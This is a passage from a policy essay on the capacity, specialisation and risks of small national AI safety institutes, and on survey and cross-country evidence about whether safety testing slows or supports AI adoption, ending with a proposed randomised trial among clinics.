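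| Evaluations the computing money would cover | A$1.62m divided by A$100,800 | 16 |

The institute would run out of staff time well before it ran out of money for computing. Suppose nine of the 15 people are testers, each with ten working months a year. If they spend half their time building tests, advising ministers and working with other institutes, 45 months remain for evaluations. A large evaluation that takes three people two months uses six of these, so the institute could complete about seven a year.

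Seven evaluations is a respectable number compared with UK AISI's record. According to hey.paris, UK AISI tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years or so, though many of its tests were probably more thorough. But if the average salary had to be A$300,000, the same money would employ nine people instead of 15, and the estimated number of evaluations would fall to about four.

Smaller tests are much cheaper. To repeat the second exercise in a new language, a team would have to grade about 1,400 responses from two models. One person spending two minutes on each could read them all in about 47 hours. Translating the prompts well and having a second person check the grades might take several more weeks. Even a team of five could manage that, but it would struggle to build anything like UK AISI's simulated network.

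### Hiring people and choosing a speciality

A small institute will rarely outbid a frontier lab for staff. UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it can offer them unreleased models to work on, a large team and influence over what developers fix. An institute without these would find it harder to make up for lower pay.

A small institute can partly solve its staffing problem by borrowing people. Australia drew on its national science agency, and Japan's institute has part-time staff from industry. Labs also compete less for the people needed for language work. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, some involving M-Pesa, a mobile payment service popular in Kenya. Someone who knows how phone fraud works in Kenya can contribute a lot to such a test without having trained a model.

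If these people tried to cover everything, very few would work on each subject. hey.paris found that Australia's early job advertisements covered weapons misuse, hacking, loss of control over AI, influence on public opinion, and broader risks to society. The nine testers in the illustration would average fewer than two per subject, so one resignation could end the work on hacking.

The blog suggests that small institutes specialise, for example in a particular risk or in the problems of countries that import AI. Canada could build on its work in Farsi, Cantonese and Telugu, and Singapore could build on its software for testing finished products. A speciality also gives an institute something to trade. For example, it could offer new findings about agents in Farsi in return for a look at UK AISI's hacking tests.

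Some duplication is still worth paying for. If a second team repeats an important test and gets a different result, one of the teams has probably made a mistake that both governments need to know about. In the third exercise, Canada's section reports a pass rate of 57% for one agent on the English tasks and France's section reports 60%, perhaps because the two teams treated unclear cases differently. Even this small difference could matter to a government that had set a minimum score.

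Specialising means relying on other countries for everything else, so it works better where governments already share results or staff. It could also leave a serious risk uncovered if every small institute specialises in languages because they are cheap to test. A country with a large chemical industry, for example, may need a couple of people who understand chemical weapons, even if they never run a large evaluation.

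### Whether a tiny institute gives false comfort

The most serious objection to a tiny institute is that it could make a country less careful. A minister might truthfully announce that government testers have examined a hospital chatbot, and the hospital might then stop checking it. If the testers relied on an automatic grader like the one in the Japanese test, they might have missed half of the bad responses. Patients would then be worse off than if the hospital had known it had to check the chatbot itself.

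The joint exercises support this objection. The Farsi agent looked safe because it was incompetent, and a misnamed file made models look worse at hacking than they were. A tester who missed either problem would have underestimated the danger. The teams caught both because they had time to read the records, which a team of five under pressure to answer a minister quickly might not have.

A country without an institute can have false comfort too, because its hospital may believe the company's sales brochure. Even a small team can disprove a claim in the brochure with one clear failure, though it usually shouldn't try to show that a product is safe. According to UK AISI's summary of what the network's members agree on, evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for example by reading transcripts. A small institute may have to run half as many tests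 to leave time for reading.

The objection is stronger when an institute is expected to approve products than when it only reports faults. In a report on the hospital's chatbot, the institute could state that the testers tried 700 questions in Korean, that a person read every answer, and that they didn't test whether the chatbot leaks patients' records. The hospital would then know that it still had to test for leaks itself.

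## Whether safety testing slows adoption or supports it

A hospital that reads a frank test report might buy a chatbot sooner because it knows what it is getting, or it might lose interest in chatbots altogether. People who disagree about an institute's purpose often also disagree about which reaction is more common. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neither has affected adoption much so far, because most firms that don't use AI give reasons that have little to do with safety.

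### How a test could change what people buy

Testing could slow adoption in four ways. A developer might delay a product while it waits for results. It might raise its prices to cover the cost of preparing for the tests. A newspaper might report that a chatbot gave government testers a recipe for anthrax, and a school might then drop its plans to use one. Or legislators might read the same findings and pass a law that discourages firms from adopting AI.

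Testing could also support adoption. A buyer who doubts a supplier's claims might believe a government tester. A comparison of several products could help a clinic choose one that works. And if a developer repairs a fault that testers found, fewer projects fail, so other clinics hear about fewer failures.

Delay is probably a minor problem for ordinary buyers. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a 2025 British government survey, found that 71% of the firms that had adopted AI had been considering it for about a year beforehand. A 30-day wait for a newer model, such as the preview period the American government asks for, would make little difference to them. It would matter more to a bank that needs the newest model to find flaws in its software before hackers do.

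Whether a company can avoid the cost of testing depends on who demands the test. UK AISI can't force a company to take part, so one that finds the process too expensive can decline. But if hospitals required a government test report in every tender, a small supplier would have to get one or lose the business. Testing would work much like regulation for that supplier, even without a change in the law.

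Safety testing without regulation is different from regulation, but people on both sides use evidence about one to argue about the other. A firm's complaint about AI rules is not an argument against a safety institute that makes no rules. On the other side, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, claims that well-designed regulation can speed up adoption by unlocking investment and increasing public trust. If that is true, it supports well-designed regulation but is little evidence about the effect of testing alone.

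The same paper argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because enforcement would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies and a private assurance market would handle most product checks, while the institute developed the standards. Any effect on adoption would then be indirect, since a clinic, for example, would see a private auditor's certificate and might never hear of the institute whose methods the auditor had used.

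### Trust fell while use rose

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of public trust in AI, questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries at the end of 2024. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. People who trusted AI more also used it more, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that link may exist because people come to trust tools they have used and found helpful.

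The researchers had also surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

| Share of respondents in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Worry about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Use AI at work (employees) | 54% | 67% |
| Say their organisation uses AI (employees) | 34% | 71% |

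The two surveys had separate samples, so they can't show how any one person's views changed. But overall, use grew while trust fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must trust AI before they will use it. The surveys can't rule out that use would have grown even faster if trust had held up.

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor was a combined measure of belief that current laws make AI safe and that companies, governments and other bodies will use it in the public's interest. It had a weight of 0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. The measure didn't cover government testing, so the result isn't direct evidence that safety institutes would raise trust. All the answers also came from one questionnaire, and people who feel good about AI will tend to answer every part of it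 favorably.

The small weight for perceived risks is weak evidence that alarming test results won't scare off users. But the survey took place well before the incidents of 2026, and a story about a government website could deter people more than a general worry does because it is more vivid.

One survey question came close to covering an institute's work. It listed eight safeguards, and an average of 83% of respondents agreed that a given safeguard would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Agreement was highest, at 86%, for the right to keep one's data out of the system. It was 83% for compliance with international AI standards and lowest, at 74%, for assurance by an independent third party.

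That is still a large majority, but respondents can approve of a safeguard without giving anything up, so the answers don't show that anyone would buy a product because it had passed a test. Among employees who never used AI at work, 58% gave as a reason that the tools weren't helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12% said that they didn't trust them. Distrust was more common in a few rich countries, including Australia and the Netherlands, but only 15% to 20% gave it as a reason there.

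Some people already trust AI too much. Two-thirds of employees who used it at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. A good test report might lead these people to use AI less for some tasks, which a government would count as a failure if it measured success only by the amount of use.

### What firms say holds them back

For DSIT's survey, interviewers telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, then spoke to 100 of them at greater length. Only 16% used AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to.

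DSIT's finding that firms considered ethical concerns the most significant barrier is based only on the minority of firms that had such concerns. The last column below multiplies the share of firms that named each barrier by the share of those firms that called it significant.

| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of those, called it significant | Rough share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
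| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

An institute can do little for a builder who sees no use for AI, or for a shop whose staff don't know how to use it. It might help with some ethical concerns, such as the fear that a recruitment tool is unfair. In the longer interviews, most businesses said their doubts about trust had not stopped or delayed them.

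The figure for regulation counts firms that find the rules unclear, not necessarily too strict. When DSIT's interviewers asked what would help, some firms said clearer regulation and industry standards. Among firms that planned to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as a barrier, so this barrier may matter most to those closest to buying.

In newer figures from Britain's Office for National Statistics, 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers to adopting AI in June 2026. Firms that did report barriers most often cited a lack of expertise, which affected about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size, and fewer cited regulation.

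European figures seem to give legal worries much more weight. In *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's analysis of Eurostat data for 2025, the most common reason was a lack of expertise, at 70%, followed by unclear legal consequences at 54% and worries about data protection at 53%. The data protection figure had risen by about four percentage points in a year.

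But these percentages cover only firms that had considered AI and weren't using it. BCCI puts that group at 11.1% of EU firms with ten or more employees, so each of the two legal worries held back about 6% of all firms. Euronews (2026) gives somewhat higher shares, 7.5% for legal uncertainty and 8% for privacy. On either set of figures, far fewer than half of European firms avoid AI for legal reasons.

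Large firms that can afford lawyers also worry about the legal implications of AI. In 2024, 58% of German firms that had considered AI but didn't use it cited unclear legal implications, and the share was the same among those with 250 or more employees, according to the German statistics office's *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (Destatis, 2025).

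The best evidence for the view that rules slow firms down comes from a broader British survey, DSIT's *Insights from the UK Innovation Diffusion and Adoption Survey*, which draws on 4,595 responses about 20 technologies. Government regulation was the most common barrier, though only 19% named it. About 40% said that proof of a technology's effectiveness had helped them adopt it.

Small firms want similar proof. According to *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, which reports a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms by the research company Strand Partners, their barriers to adoption are cost, skills and a need to see that the technology works. An institute that wants to increase adoption would do better to test how often a chatbot gives customers the wrong refund than whether it will help someone build a weapon, because only the refund test gives firms that evidence.

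### Why comparing countries settles little

If institutes had a large effect on adoption, adoption might differ between countries with and without them. The available figures show no such pattern. They use three different measures, so only numbers in the table that share a measure are comparable.

| Country | National institute | AI use | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | None confirmed | 70.1% | People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, early 2026 |
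| United States | Yes | 31.3% | As above |
| Denmark | None confirmed | 42.0% | Firms that used AI, 2025 |
| Finland | None confirmed | 37.8% | As above |
| Sweden | None confirmed | 35.0% | As above |
| Romania | None confirmed | 5.2% | As above |
| United States | Yes | 43% | Workers who used generative AI in their job, early 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 36% | As above |

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) provides the figures for people aged 15 to 64. *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), in Cyprus Mail, reports Eurostat's figures for firms. ONS cites the figures for workers from research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

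The Emirates' example doesn't show that a country does better without an institute. Romania doesn't have one either, and its firms use AI about an eighth as much as Danish firms do. Denmark also has no national institute, and both countries are subject to the EU's AI Act and its AI Office, so neither the law nor the lack of an institute can explain this gap. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes Europe's lag behind the United States more to scarce capital and skills than to the AI Act.

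Finland counts against the theory that trust drives adoption. It had the lowest public trust in AI of the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, yet a year later its firms ranked second in the EU for AI use. This may be partly because the people who answer a trust survey aren't usually the ones who choose a company's software.

Richer countries have better internet connections, more office jobs and more money for software. Microsoft estimates AI use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. Language matters as well. AI use rose most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, and Microsoft partly credits better AI in Asian languages. South Korea and Japan have institutes in the network but Thailand doesn't, so these increases are not good evidence that institutes raise adoption.

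The adoption figures are unreliable. In Britain, 35% of firms use AI according to an ONS survey that asks businesses which technologies they use, but 71% do according to a survey of senior executives that the ONS cites. That gap is larger than most differences between neighbouring countries. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own products, scaled up to the whole population, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

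Looking at one country over time gives only slightly better evidence. The share of British firms using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, and UK AISI opened near the start of that period. So a well-funded institute didn't prevent rapid growth, but these figures don't show whether growth would have been faster or slower without it. The share of Danish firms using AI rose by 14.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 without a national institute, and changes that large could easily hide an institute's effect.

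A government might also set up an institute because its citizens already use AI a great deal, and the institute would then appear to have increased adoption. Workplace bans on AI may be similarly hard to separate from the behaviour that prompted them. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees were more likely to report breaking rules or uploading sensitive data at organisations that had banned generative AI (67%) than at those without a policy (33%). The bans probably didn't cause the whole difference. Some employers may have imposed one because staff were already misusing AI, and employees without a policy have fewer rules to break.

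### Governments say that adoption depends on trust

Governments with AI safety institutes often say that AI adoption depends on trust. Britain's 2026 Budget said that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure", according to Professional Security (2026). The country's AI Security Institute has written that people's trust in AI and their use of it depend on a shared understanding of why it behaves as it does. India's guidelines say that adoption will stagnate without trust.

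Taken literally, these claims are too strong. Adoption grew quickly in 2023 and 2024 while trust declined, and few users can have understood much about why the systems behaved as they did, since even their developers don't fully know.

A weaker claim is more plausible, that trust will matter more as firms move on to riskier uses. Most use is still shallow. ONS found that only 10% of British firms using AI used it extensively, and that the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm had risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. A company may let staff draft emails with a chatbot it doesn't much trust, because a person reads each email before it goes out. It would need more confidence before it let an agent pay invoices, and evidence of whether that confidence was justified would then matter more too.

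This is a reasonable guess, but the surveys don't test it. They mostly measure whether a person or firm uses AI at all, so they count a weekly question to ChatGPT much the same as an automated benefits office.

Security could also affect adoption without changing anyone's opinion. If testers help a developer fix a vulnerability before criminals find it, a hospital's system keeps running and its staff never learn there was a problem, so the benefit would not appear in a survey of attitudes.

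### Delayed products and reassured buyers

A few documented cases would be more informative than another survey. Useful examples would be a product whose release date moved because of an institute's finding, or a public body that refused to buy a system but changed its mind after reading an institute's report.

The best-known British tests don't clearly show whether safety testing slows adoption or supports it. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, but announced that decision six days before UK AISI published its findings, though the institute's private advice may have played a part. With other models, the institute usually reports faults to the developer in private, so outsiders can't tell whether a fix took an afternoon or delayed a launch by weeks.

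The British government and its cyber security centre have used UK AISI's results to warn organisations about attacks. A firm that reads such a warning might spend more on defence, or hesitate to connect an AI agent to its network. Neither response shows whether the firm would have bought a particular product.

Reporting test findings privately helps relations with developers but makes it hard to study how testing affects adoption. For each test, an institute could record when the developer planned to release the model, when it received the findings, what it changed and when it released the model. After a year or two, the institute could publish aggregate results without naming companies. Public bodies could note in their procurement files whether a test report influenced a purchase.

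### A trial that could settle the matter

A randomised trial would give a much firmer answer than either surveys or records. Suppose 900 clinics are considering software that answers patients' questions, and an institute has tested six such products. The organisers could divide the clinics at random into three groups of 300:

- one group receives only the suppliers' own information;
- another also receives the institute's reports on all six products;
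- the last receives the suppliers' information and a short course on choosing and using the software, at about the same cost per clinic as the reports.

The training group is there because firms complain about skills far more than about safety. If training raised adoption and the reports didn't, a government that cared only about adoption should fund training instead.

The same laws would apply to all the clinics throughout, so regulation couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The organisers would record how many clinics bought a product within a year, which one they chose and how long they took. Six months after each purchase they would check how much staff used the software, how often it made serious mistakes and whether the clinic had abandoned it.

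Which products clinics buy matters as much as how many they buy. If clinics with the reports bought more of the products that tested well and fewer of those that tested badly, the reports would be improving their choices, even if total sales stayed the same. If those clinics bought less of everything, including the products that tested well, that would support the fear that testing puts people off.

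If 20% of clinics would buy without any help and the reports raised that to 30%, a trial with 300 clinics per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to only 25% with the same probability would take almost 1,100 clinics per group. A small country might not have that many, so several members of the network could run the trial together.

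The trial would have two practical difficulties. Clinics without the reports might borrow them from a neighbour. Assigning whole regions to a group would reduce this but require a larger trial. The institute would also have to withhold ordinary findings from some clinics for a year. Withholding news of a dangerous fault would be unethical, so the institute would have to warn every clinic at once and drop the product from the trial.

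The trial wouldn't show whether testing delays new products. Since an institute never has time to test everything, it could measure this by inviting companies to submit products, choosing by lot which to test first, and comparing their release dates with those of the products still waiting. Companies that volunteer may be unusually cooperative, so the result might not apply to the rest.

Learning what founding an institute does to a whole country would take longer than getting an answer from the clinics, which could take about two years. Germany's institute is still in preparation, so researchers could record how German firms' use of AI changes each year before and after it opens, and compare that with similar EU countries that don't found one. The AI Act applies to all of them, which removes one large difference. But with only one new institute and yearly swings as big as Denmark's, this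 comparison would detect only a very large effect.
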